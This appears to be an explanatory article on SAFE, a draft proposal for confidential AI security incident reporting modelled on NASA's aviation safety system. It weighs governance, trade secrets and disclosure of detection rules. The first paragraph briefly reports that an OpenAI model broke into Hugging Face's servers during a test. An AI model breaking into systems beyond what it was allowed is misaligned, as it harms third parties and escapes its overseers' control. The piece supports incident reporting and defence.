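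Organizations would confidentially report security incidents and near misses to SAFE, which would notify others affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. It would review the model and everything around it, including tools, monitoring and human decisions. During a test, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, one of SAFE's drafters. An exchange limited to AI developers might have left Hugging Face out.

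The proposal's example is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential channel for safety reports. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so people can report a mistake without sending it straight to the authority that might punish them. Airlines must still report accidents separately, which suggests that voluntary and mandatory reporting can coexist. AI companies may be more reluctant to report incidents, because each report could reveal trade secrets or lead to a lawsuit, and there are so few leading developers that readers might guess who submitted an anonymous report.

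SAFE is still a draft, so it has no track record. Its plan to publish reusable tests and rules for detecting attacks would help organizations that can't join a private exchange, though attackers could study the same rules to avoid detection. SAFE could send the most sensitive rules to affected organizations first and publish general advice immediately. SAFE also proposes independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. This independence would matter most when a report embarrassed a company that helped set up the exchange.
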